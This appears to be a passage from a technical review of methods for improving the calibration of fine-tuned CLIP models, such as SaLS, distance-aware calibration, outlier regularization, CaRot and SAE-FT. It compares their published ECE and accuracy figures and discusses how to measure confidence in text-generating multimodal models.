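Earlier work on ordinary classifiers attributed poor calibration to the norm, or length, of the logit vector. Murugesan and colleagues point out that adding 10 to a set of positive logits increases the norm without changing any probability. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens their range, the gap between the largest and smallest, and raises the top probability. In their measurements, the tuned models that were worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP had smaller norms and wider ranges.

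Their remedies tie the range to the one that zero-shot CLIP gives for the same image. Let $l$ be the tuned model's logits and $l^0$ the zero-shot logits. The rescaled logits are

$$l'=\frac{R(l^0)}{R(l)}\,(l-\min l)+\min l^0.$$

- **ZS-Norm** applies this rescaling during training, before computing the cross-entropy.
- **Penalty** leaves the logits alone and adds a cost for every logit outside the zero-shot range:

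$$10\sum_{k}\bigl[\max(0,\,l_k-\max l^0)+\max(0,\,\min l^0-l_k)\bigr].$$

- **SaLS** (sample-adaptive logit scaling) trains as usual and applies the rescaling only at test time.

SaLS amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, $T=R(l)/R(l^0)$. If tuning widened the range from 12 to 15, the temperature is 1.25. A margin of 4 then shrinks to 3.2, and confidence in a two-class case falls from 0.982 to 0.961. SaLS needs no labelled data. Unlike the shift-aware correction by Lv and colleagues, it is also unaffected when all similarities rise by the same amount, which is harmless.

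Murugesan and colleagues trained on 16 images per ImageNet class and averaged the results over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. With ViT-B/16, they obtained:

| Method | OOD accuracy (%) | OOD ECE | ECE with ZS-Norm | ECE with Penalty | ECE with SaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.15 | 0.0478 | – | – | – |
| CoOp | 58.41 | 0.0661 | 0.0435 | 0.0491 | 0.0490 |
| TaskRes | 58.01 | 0.0752 | 0.0572 | 0.0665 | 0.0621 |
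| CLIP-Adapter | 50.61 | 0.0782 | 0.1253 | 0.0638 | 0.0438 |
| TIP-Adapter | 35.86 | 0.6363 | 0.5827 | 0.4098 | 0.4437 |

The accuracy given here for TIP-Adapter is the average of its four separate results, because the 25.86% in the paper's summary table is evidently a misprint. That error makes the paper's reported gains for TIP-Adapter 10 points too large.

Penalty and SaLS lowered ECE for every method in the table, and SaLS did so without changing training. ZS-Norm worked best for CoOp and TaskRes but made CLIP-Adapter much worse. Murugesan and colleagues suspect that the original logits can drift during training because the loss depends only on the rescaled ones.

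TIP-Adapter is the clearest evidence that the logit range is only part of the explanation. After SaLS, its range equals zero-shot CLIP's on every image, yet its ECE is still nine times as high. The range doesn't measure how the logits are distributed between the extremes. Logits of 30, 28 and 10 have the same range as logits of 30, 12 and 10, but the first set gives a confidence of 0.88 and the second almost 1. A cache that strongly favors one class could produce the second pattern.

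SaLS can also make the opposite error and lower the confidence for no good reason. If the lowest of the logits 30, 28 and 10 drops to 0, the confidence stays at 0.88, but the range grows from 20 to 30. SaLS would then shrink the margin between the top two classes from 2 to 1.33, which lowers the confidence to 0.79.

The zero-shot range also works as a target only because zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated on these sets. With CoOp on ResNet-50, halving the target range raised ECE from 0.0782 to 0.2444, and quartering it raised ECE to 0.3772. A range fixed at the zero-shot level could also be too narrow if tuning makes the model much more accurate.

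### Why the scores do not compare with those for full fine-tuning

CoOp's OOD ECE of 0.0661 is lower than CaRot's 0.0791, but the two experiments start from different baselines. Zero-shot CLIP has a mean ECE of 0.0478 in the tests by Murugesan and colleagues and 0.0736 in those by Oh and colleagues, although both use OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

The prompts are a more likely cause of the difference than ObjectNet, which Oh and colleagues include and Murugesan and colleagues do not. On the four sets that both papers use, zero-shot accuracy is 59.46% in one paper and 57.15% in the other, and Tu and colleagues found that a single template gives both lower accuracy and lower calibration error than the set of 80. ObjectNet explains very little of the difference, since the mean from Oh and colleagues is still 0.0727 without it.

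Comparing each method with the zero-shot model from its own paper is safer. CoOp's ECE is 1.4 times its zero-shot value, and CaRot's is 1.07 times. CaRot's ECE therefore stays closer to the zero-shot level, although CaRot changes every weight and trains on all of ImageNet.

### New classes

In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied calibration on new classes with seven tuning methods and 11 datasets, including images of flowers, aircraft and textures as well as satellite images. They found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes used for training and overconfident on new ones. This may be surprising, since training usually makes a model more confident on the classes it was trained on.

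Wang, Li and Wei used the same 11 datasets and found that the pattern depends on the method. Their results, with ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, were:

| Method | Accuracy, trained classes (%) | ECE, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes (%) | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.49 | 0.0358 | 74.32 | 0.0461 |
| CoOp | 82.97 | 0.0307 | 61.74 | 0.1458 |
| KgCoOp | 82.29 | 0.0582 | 72.21 | 0.0448 |
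| MaPLe | 82.11 | 0.0275 | 73.89 | 0.0546 |

CoOp is well calibrated on the classes it was trained on but badly overconfident on new ones. KgCoOp is well calibrated on new classes but underconfident on those it was trained on.

Wang, Li and Wei explain both results by the spread of the text vectors, which they measure as the average distance from each vector to its nearest neighbors. For an image vector $x$, the gap between the logits of two classes is

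$$s\,x\cdot(w_1-w_2).$$

Moving the two text vectors 50% further apart along the same line therefore widens the gap by 50%. CoOp keeps the image vectors fixed, so training with cross-entropy separates the classes by spreading the text vectors apart. Because all classes share the trained prompt, the text vectors of new classes spread out too. Confidence rises on both trained and new classes, but accuracy rises only on the trained ones. KgCoOp's penalty prevents the spread, which keeps confidence near the zero-shot level while accuracy on the trained classes still rises above zero-shot accuracy.

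The account leaves out the main reason CoOp is overconfident on new classes, which is that it classifies them less accurately than zero-shot CLIP does. Its accuracy on them was 12.6 percentage points lower in Wang, Li and Wei's averages over the 11 datasets, although they describe accuracy as nearly unchanged. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence on new classes was at least 0.697 (its accuracy minus its ECE), and CoOp's was at most 0.763. Confidence can therefore have risen by at most 6.6 percentage points, about half as much as accuracy fell.

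### Correcting each class by its distance

A temperature fitted on the trained classes does not fix calibration on new classes. For CoOp, Wang and colleagues found that it lowered ECE on new classes only from 0.1384 to 0.1295. For ProDA, another prompt-tuning method, it lowered ECE on ImageNet's trained classes from 0.0482 to 0.0194 but raised it on the new ones from 0.0159 to 0.0390. ProDA was underconfident on the trained classes, so the fitted temperature raised confidence on all classes.

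Distance-aware calibration (DAC) gives each new class its own correction. It rests on the observation that a tuned model is most overconfident about classes whose text vectors lie far from those of the trained classes. The procedure is:

1. For a new class $c$, compute the mean distance $d_c$ from its text vector to the five nearest trained classes in the original CLIP.
2. Compute the same distance $d'_c$ in the tuned model.
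3. Whenever the tuned model predicts class $c$, multiply all logits for that image by

$$\gamma_c=\exp(d_c-d'_c).$$

If tuning has raised the mean distance from 0.5 to 0.8, $\gamma_c$ is 0.74. A margin of 5 then becomes 3.7, and the confidence in a two-class case falls from 0.993 to 0.976. For trained classes, $\gamma_c$ is 1, so the correction leaves confidence unchanged. The correction uses only class names, so a developer can calculate it before any image of a new class arrives. However, the developer must know which classes were in the training set.

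DAC lowered CoOp's mean ECE on new classes from 0.1384 to 0.0700. A temperature fitted on labelled images of the new classes did slightly worse, at 0.0756, and raised ECE on the trained classes from 0.0295 to 0.1305. DAC changed confident predictions the most. On a dataset of textures, when CoOp's confidence was near 0.9, it exceeded accuracy by 42 percentage points, and DAC reduced this gap to 11. DAC had little left to correct in methods that already restrain the text vectors, such as KgCoOp, whose ECE went from 0.0436 to 0.0432.

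Wang and colleagues also tested FLYP, which trains both encoders with the contrastive loss. Its ECE on new classes was 0.1327, almost the same as CoOp's, so freezing the backbone, as CoOp does, evidently did not protect calibration in this test. DAC lowered FLYP's ECE to 0.1040.

### Training with outlier words

DAC does not correct CoOp's wrong predictions. Wang, Li and Wei's Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR) acts during training and can also preserve accuracy. It holds the text vectors of words outside the training set in place while letting those of the trained classes move freely.

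The words come from WordNet, an English lexical database of more than 150,000 words. Wang, Li and Wei remove the trained classes, rank the remaining nouns by their average similarity to those classes, and keep the most similar ones. At each training step they draw a random batch of $B$ words and add a penalty to the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOR}}=1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos(w'_b,w_b),$$

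where $w_b$ is the text vector of word $b$ with a hand-written prompt and $w'_b$ is its vector with the trained prompt. KgCoOp uses a similar penalty on the trained classes themselves, which is why it holds down confidence there too.

DOR reduced CoOp's ECE from 0.1458 to 0.0649 on new classes and from 0.0307 to 0.0267 on trained classes. Accuracy on new classes rose from 61.74% to 72.01%. If overconfidence accounts for all of the ECE, mean confidence on new classes rose from 0.763 to 0.785. DOR thus improved CoOp's calibration by restoring its accuracy, while DAC, which cannot change predictions, improved it by lowering confidence.

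WordNet contains the names of the new classes, so DOR could be training on them. When Wang, Li and Wei removed those names from the word list, ECE on new classes rose only to 0.0677. In a separate comparison, the choice of words made little difference, with an ECE of 0.0709 for similar words, 0.0733 for random ones and 0.0772 for the least similar ones. Using the actual new classes lowered it to 0.0434, but a developer would not know them in advance.

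DOR also helps with shifted images of familiar classes, which it was not designed for. On the four shifted ImageNet sets, it lowered CoOp's mean ECE from 0.0718 to 0.0489, almost the zero-shot value, and raised its accuracy from 57.72% to 59.73%. MaPLe's ECE fell less, from 0.0523 to 0.0458. On ordinary ImageNet photos, DOR slightly raised ECE for both.

### Controlling margins and text vectors together

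Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, add one term for each kind of miscalibration. The first is meant to correct underconfidence on trained classes. It uses the margin $m_i$, the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, and rewards margins that are large on average but similar across the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\alpha\,\text{mean}(m_i)+\beta\,\text{Var}(m_i).$$

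The second term is meant to prevent overconfidence on new classes. It keeps the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the text vectors close to those of the original CLIP, $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{moment}}=\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma-\Sigma_0\rVert_F^2.$$

This constrains the text vectors as a group but leaves each one some freedom to move. For example, if two classes swapped vectors, the term would not change, whereas KgCoOp would penalize both moves.

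With both terms, CoOp's ECE on new classes fell from 0.1245 to 0.0479 and MaPLe's from 0.0576 to 0.0423. This improvement seems to come entirely from the second term. Averaged over the ten datasets in the paper's ablation, MaPLe's ECE on new classes was 0.0615 without either term, 0.0615 with the margin term alone and 0.0448 with both. (The paper prints 0.0509 as the average for the margin term alone, which does not match its ten separate values.) A margin term cannot be expected to help on new classes, because it raises confidence and the model is already overconfident on them.

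On trained classes, CoOp's ECE fell from 0.0635 to 0.0293, but temperature scaling did equally well, with 0.0296. CoOp's starting value is about twice the 0.0307 that Wang, Li and Wei measured. Accuracy was 83.06% for temperature-scaled CoOp and 81.00% for plain CoOp. Temperature scaling cannot change accuracy, so these figures must come from separate training runs, which could also explain some of the differences in ECE.

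For shifted ImageNet images, Sharifdeen and colleagues report MaPLe only:

| MaPLe | Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-V2 ECE | ImageNet-Sketch ECE | ImageNet-A ECE | ImageNet-R ECE | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new terms | 68.56 | 0.0314 | 0.0394 | 0.0252 | 0.0314 | 0.0319 |
| With both terms | 68.37 | 0.0309 | 0.0391 | 0.0221 | 0.0205 | 0.0282 |

The improvement is small and comes mostly from ImageNet-R. In the same test, ZS-Norm and Penalty, two methods from Murugesan and colleagues, raised MaPLe's mean ECE to 0.0541 and 0.0576. They had found, however, that limiting the logit range improved every prompt-tuning method they tried.

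This test's setup is hard to reconcile with other work. Sharifdeen and colleagues report 68.31% accuracy for MaPLe on ImageNet-A, while Wang, Li and Wei measured 47.66%. The difference could arise if the model chose among fewer classes in this test. Sharifdeen and colleagues also report results for trained and new classes in separate tables, but MaPLe's accuracies in the two tables differ by at most 0.01 points on all four datasets. Two separate halves of the classes would be very unlikely to give such similar accuracies, so the tables probably describe nearly the same test.

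### Prompts or weights inside the encoder?

Most of these studies compare one kind of prompt tuning with another. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (Singha, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2025) compares prompt tuning with small changes inside the encoder. The study uses federated learning, in which many clients train on their own private data and send only the trained parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends the result back for the next round.

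They simulated 100 clients with different mixes of classes and trained for 50 rounds. Five of the methods they call backbone fine-tuning keep CLIP's original weights mostly frozen: AdaptFormer inserts small adapter layers, LayerNorm tuning trains the normalization layers, and LoRA, VeRA and DoRA add low-rank updates. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes, some of the federated results were:

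| Method | What it trains | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL (federated CoOp) | Text prompt | 92.42 | 0.0494 |
| FedPHA | Prompt | 93.72 | 0.0459 |
| VPT | Visual prompt | 95.29 | 0.0353 |
| AdaptFormer | Adapter layers in the encoder | 96.80 | 0.0300 |

Singha and colleagues conclude that AdaptFormer, LoRA and DoRA offer the best balance of accuracy and calibration, but that the benefits of backbone fine-tuning are "not universal". A training loss designed to improve calibration did not help PromptFL, whose ECE rose from 0.0494 to 0.0498.

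Visual prompt tuning (VPT) trains prompt vectors for the image encoder, but its ECE of 0.0353 is nearly three-quarters of the way from PromptFL's to AdaptFormer's. Whether a method adapts the image side or the text side may therefore matter as much as whether it trains prompts or layers.

Federated training appeared to make the calibration of prompt tuning much worse. On CIFAR-100, CoOp's ECE was 0.0193 with all the data in one place and 0.0927 in the federated version. Some of this increase may come from the measurement, because Singha and colleagues compute ECE for each client and then average the results. If 100 clients share CIFAR's 10,000 test images, each has only about 100. A perfectly calibrated model with 92% accuracy would then have an average ECE of about 0.02 by chance, even with all predictions in a single bin, and more bins would increase it. This affects comparisons between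 federated methods less, because Singha and colleagues measure them all in the same way.

Much work on low-rank updates still aims mainly at accuracy. In *SD-LoRA*, Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026) train low-rank updates in CLIP's image encoder using a second network, the teacher, which links patches of the image to each other, to the whole image and to the class names. The teacher shares the encoder with the final model, so its training loss also shapes the low-rank updates. They discard the teacher after training. Across 11 datasets, accuracy was 2.4, 1.8, 3.0, 2.4 and 2.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary LoRA for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 images per class, respectively.

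Mohammad and colleagues also claim better calibration and robustness to shifted images, but two features of the design could work against calibration. The teacher supplies no soft predictions for the model to match, so it lacks the mechanism by which CaRot's teacher limits confidence. The final logits also include a cache of training images, as in TIP-Adapter:

$$\text{logits}=\text{zero-shot logits}+\omega\cdot\text{cache logits}.$$

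If match scores are at most 1, each stored image adds at most 1 to the cache logit of its class. With 16 images per class, the cache can then raise a class's logit by up to $16\omega$, compared with $\omega$ for a single image. The $\omega$ that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration, and the best $\omega$ for calibration may change with the number of training images.

### Tuning on the test image itself

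Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no labels. It makes 64 altered copies of each test image and adjusts the prompt by one step to lower the entropy of the predictions, which rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. With ResNet-50 on 11 datasets, Murugesan and colleagues found that TPT raised mean accuracy from 56.03% to 58.03% but more than doubled ECE, from 0.0504 to 0.1127. Adding SaLS reduced TPT's ECE to 0.0926. C-TPT, a version that also controls the spread of the text vectors, averaged 57.54% accuracy and an ECE of 0.0603 over the 11 separate results, and adding SaLS lowered its ECE to 0.0495, about the zero-shot level. Sharifdeen and colleagues note that C-TPT and O-TPT, which uses orthogonality constraints, both try to increase the spread of the text vectors and need extra computation for each prediction. Wang, Li and Wei attribute CoOp's overconfidence on new classes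 to a wider spread, so spread alone cannot determine whether a tuned model is well calibrated.

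## Do the results hold beyond CLIP and ImageNet?

CaRot's calibration results come from three CLIP models tested on ImageNet and its shifted versions. *TRACER*, whose method also combines contrastive fine-tuning with self-distillation, relies on the same kind of tests and adds only a small experiment on handwritten digits, which measures accuracy. Neither paper includes wildlife, satellite or medical images.

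The results vary even among the three CLIP models. With ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, CaRot's ECE on shifted images was within 8% of the zero-shot value. With ResNet-50, it was 0.1714, lower than FLYP's 0.2127 but 1.8 times the zero-shot value. CaRot's accuracy with ResNet-50 was within 0.01 points of FLYP's. *TRACER* reports CaRot's ECE on ResNet-50 as 0.2109, almost no improvement over FLYP, although its other figures for CaRot on this encoder match those from Oh and colleagues.

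Oh and colleagues say they tested nothing larger than ViT-L because of limited resources. They call for tests on the larger ViT-H and ViT-G, where they expect their theorem's assumptions to be more realistic. They also tested only CLIP-like models, and suggest trying language models next because the theorem is not specific to images and text. *TRACER* lists similar limits, along with its assumption of linear encoders and its lack of experiments on multimodal language models, which generate text from images.

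### SAE-FT

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing method called SAE-FT, reports results for CaRot on other kinds of images. It first measures how far standard fine-tuning moves CLIP's image features, using a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of features are identical apart from rotation and uniform scaling. On ImageNet's test photos, the fine-tuned features scored only 0.40 against the original ones. This is more direct evidence of feature drift than the change in shape bias, and it shows that the drift affects even familiar images.

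SAE-FT limits the drift with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 features, and only 16 can be active for any one image. Many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as a type of ship. The method works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the original model's image vectors, then freeze it.
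2. For each training image, compute the image vector and its features with the original encoder ($r^0$ and $s^0$) and with the encoder in training ($r$ and $s$).
3. Update the encoder and a linear classifier to minimize cross-entropy plus

$$\lambda_1\bigl\lVert (r-r^0)-W_d(s-s^0)\bigr\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k|.$$

Here $W_d$ converts features back into an image vector and $p$ is the size of the dictionary. The left-hand term penalizes changes that the dictionary cannot express. The right-hand term penalizes activating features that were inactive in the original model, but adds little penalty for strengthening or weakening active ones. In one example, the original CLIP classified a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "pirate ship" feature had become stronger than the "schooner" feature, and the model classified the image correctly.

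Morelli and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet and on four shifted sets, without ObjectNet. They also tested SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model from Google:

| Method | CLIP, ImageNet (%) | CLIP, shifted (%) | SigLIP 2, ImageNet (%) | SigLIP 2, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 82.8 | 60.5 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.4 | – | – |
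| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 84.8 | 72.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 85.3 | 73.0 |

Both models use a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The CaRot figures come from the StarFT paper by Kim and colleagues. The 63.4% is the average of the paper's four separate results, which do not match its printed average of 63.7%. SAE-FT leads CaRot by 1.2 points on shifted images, or by 0.6 points if CaRot's score is taken as the 64.03% that Oh and colleagues measured on the same sets.

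The dictionary itself contributes little to accuracy on ImageNet. A plain penalty on the squared change in the image vector, $\lVert r-r^0\rVert^2$, gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the shifted sets. Morelli and colleagues call the difference between the two methods marginal and see the dictionary's main benefit as letting people inspect and control which features change. The dictionary also adds settings that need tuning. Allowing 32 active features instead of 16, without retuning the penalties, lowered mean accuracy on the shifted sets to 60.7%.

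Standard fine-tuning lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy on shifted images by 11.3 points, compared with 0.4 points for CLIP, so starting from a newer and more accurate model does not remove the problem. WiSE-FT and SAE-FT both more than recovered the loss.

Morelli and colleagues report no ECE or other calibration measure for any of these models, even though one of their baselines is CaRot (calibrated robust fine-tuning). High accuracy doesn't imply good calibration here, because neither of SAE-FT's penalties limits confidence. Both depend only on the image encoder, so doubling all the weights of the linear classifier would double every logit without changing either penalty. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, this would raise confidence from 0.88 to 0.98. CaRot's distillation loss compares the model's probabilities with a teacher's, so it would penalize this change unless the teacher's probabilities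 had changed in the same way.

Measuring calibration on SigLIP 2 would also require deciding how to define its confidence. SigLIP models use a sigmoid instead of CLIP's softmax, so they learn a separate yes-or-no probability for each image-text pair, and these probabilities need not sum to 1. Two captions with logits of 2 and 1 would get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73, whereas a softmax over the same logits gives 0.73 and 0.27. FLYP reuses the pretraining loss, so it would need a different loss on SigLIP. CaRot's distillation compares softmax probabilities, so it would also have to change.

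### Wildlife and satellite images

On iWildCam's animal photos and on FMoW, a collection of satellite images, CaRot does worse than standard fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues list these results for CLIP ViT-B/16, again with the CaRot figures from Kim and colleagues:

| Method | iWildCam, ID | FMoW, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 47.2 | 68.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
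| FLYP | 48.5 | 68.6 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| CaRot | 40.6 | 51.9 | 29.2 | 26.8 |
| WiSE-FT, equal weights | 38.6 | 61.5 | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, best weights | 44.8 | 69.2 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| Squared penalty on features | 48.1 | 69.2 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 69.2 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

The iWildCam scores are macro F1. The FMoW scores are accuracy in percent, and the OOD score covers only the group of images where the model does worst.

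CaRot's self-distillation is a more likely cause than its contrastive loss, since FLYP uses the same contrastive loss and does about as well as standard fine-tuning. CaRot's teacher starts as zero-shot CLIP, which classifies shifted ImageNet photos well but does poorly on these datasets. Oh and colleagues' formulas halve the contrastive loss but not the distillation loss, so the combined target is 25% hard label and 75% teacher probabilities. Equal scaling would give 40% and 60%. If the teacher gives a wrong caption 0.9 and the right one 0.1, the target is 0.675 for the wrong caption and 0.325 for the right one, so training pushes the student to give the wrong caption the higher probability.

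The teacher improves as it averages in the student's weights, but CaRot's ImageNet schedule would make this slow on a smaller dataset. With 100,000 training images and batches of 512, ten epochs take about 1,950 steps. A teacher updated every 500 steps would change only three times, and at a momentum of 0.9 the pretrained weights would still make up 73% of it at the end. If Kim and colleagues kept the ImageNet settings, updating the teacher more often or weakening the distillation might close much of the gap.

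Weight averaging has the same weakness. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned models equally worked well on ImageNet, but on iWildCam it lowered the OOD score from 35.6 to 30.8. Even the best average, with 80% of the weight on the fine-tuned model, reached only 33.1. Pulling a model back toward its pretrained state helps only if that state was good, and combining weight averaging with temperature scaling depends on this as much as CaRot does. SAE-FT has the highest OOD score on iWildCam, but its lead of 1.5 over FLYP is uncertain because its standard deviation over three runs is 1.6.

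None of these figures measures calibration. CaRot could be less accurate on iWildCam and still have a lower ECE than the other methods, or its soft targets could make it badly underconfident. The calibrated-ensembles paper by Kumar and colleagues includes satellite data, but its mean ECE under shift combines image and text tasks, so that average does not show how well calibrated a fine-tuned CLIP model would be on satellite images.

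### A Bayesian method without a calibration test

Bayesian methods estimate a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, which should help a model recognise when it is unsure. Abdi, Sun and Pan (2025), in *Bayesian Natural Gradient Fine-Tuning of CLIP Models via Kalman Filtering*, apply this idea to a small low-rank adapter on a frozen CLIP model. A Kalman filter is a procedure that updates an estimate, and the uncertainty of that estimate, each time a noisy measurement arrives. Here the estimate is the mean $\mu$ of the adapter's weights, and each batch of ten image-text pairs serves as a measurement:

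$$\mu_k=\mu_{k-1}+e^{-\alpha d_k}\,K_k\,(\mathbf{1}-\hat y_k).$$

The vector $\hat y_k$ holds the similarities of the matched pairs, which should all be 1. The gain $K_k$ is larger when the weights are uncertain and smaller when the measurements are noisy. The factor $e^{-\alpha d_k}$ shrinks the update when a distance $d_k$ shows that a batch's errors are unusually large compared with earlier batches. Abdi and colleagues show that the basic update approximates natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss.

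With 16 training images per class, the method reached 65.30% on ImageNet, slightly below the 65.51% of Tip-Adapter-F, a version of Tip-Adapter that trains its cache. On four shifted sets, it averaged 44.85%, compared with 43.61% for Tip-Adapter-F and 39.91% for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-A, however, its accuracy was 21.27%, just below zero-shot CLIP's 21.64%. Abdi and colleagues give 48.93% as the method's average on shifted data, but they include ordinary ImageNet in that average.

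They also mixed corrupted images into the training set. When a quarter of the images were corrupted, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised accuracy from 48.03% to 56.97%. When 10% or fewer were corrupted, training with $\alpha = 1$ diverged.

Abdi and colleagues write that the Bayesian formulation "inherently enables uncertainty quantification", but they support this with accuracy on shifted data and report no ECE, negative log-likelihood or Brier score. A range of weights affects confidence only if the model uses that range when making predictions. For example, if three plausible sets of weights give margins of 5, 1 and −3 for a class, the average weights might give a margin of about 1 and a confidence of 0.73, whereas averaging the three probabilities gives 0.59. The lower confidence reflects how much the three predictions differ, and a calibration test could show whether it is closer to the true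 success rate.

Another reason for doubt is that the training target includes only matched pairs. An image with similarities of 0.9 to its own class and 0.2 to another therefore counts the same as one with 0.9 to both. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, the model is almost certain in the first case and has a confidence of 0.5 in the second. Abdi and colleagues also tried a target that included the mismatched pairs, but found it worked less well.

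### Models that answer in text

A multimodal language model receives an image and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no fixed list of classes, so researchers must choose how to measure its confidence before they can calculate an ECE.

One option is to multiply the token probabilities. If the model generates "gold" with probability 0.8 and then "fish" with 0.99, the answer has a probability of 0.79. This penalizes long answers, since ten tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.60. It also mixes uncertainty about the content with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may put all its probability on answers that mean goldfish but split it between "goldfish" and "a goldfish".

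Researchers can also prompt the model to output its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the token probabilities are hidden, but the percentage is generated text and may not match those probabilities. If the fine-tuning answers contain only class names, training provides no direct feedback on these percentages.

Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers avoids both problems but requires more computation. If seven of ten sampled answers are "goldfish", the confidence is 0.7. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing, and its result depends on the sampling temperature. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the more likely one 94% of the time. The same model can therefore have three different ECEs on the same test images.

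CaRot's self-distillation does not carry over directly to text-generating models because it needs the similarity between every image and every caption in the batch. For a batch of 512, CLIP only has to encode 512 images and 512 captions, then take dot products. A text-generating model has no separate caption vector to compare with the image, so it would have to calculate how likely each caption is given each image. The model and its teacher would each have to score 262,144 pairs per step.

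A more practical version would match the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token at each position $t$ of the training answer $y$:

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(\tilde p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the image together with the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. This would still discourage near-certain predictions where the teacher is unsure. But it would preserve the teacher's uncertainty about wording as well as about content, and it would lose the text-to-image half of CaRot's loss, which asks which image fits a given caption.

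For classification, researchers can avoid most of these problems by having the model score every class name and applying a softmax to the scores. ECE and temperature scaling then work as they do for CLIP, although the model would have to score 1,000 names for each ImageNet photo. This method doesn't work for open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of answers to score.
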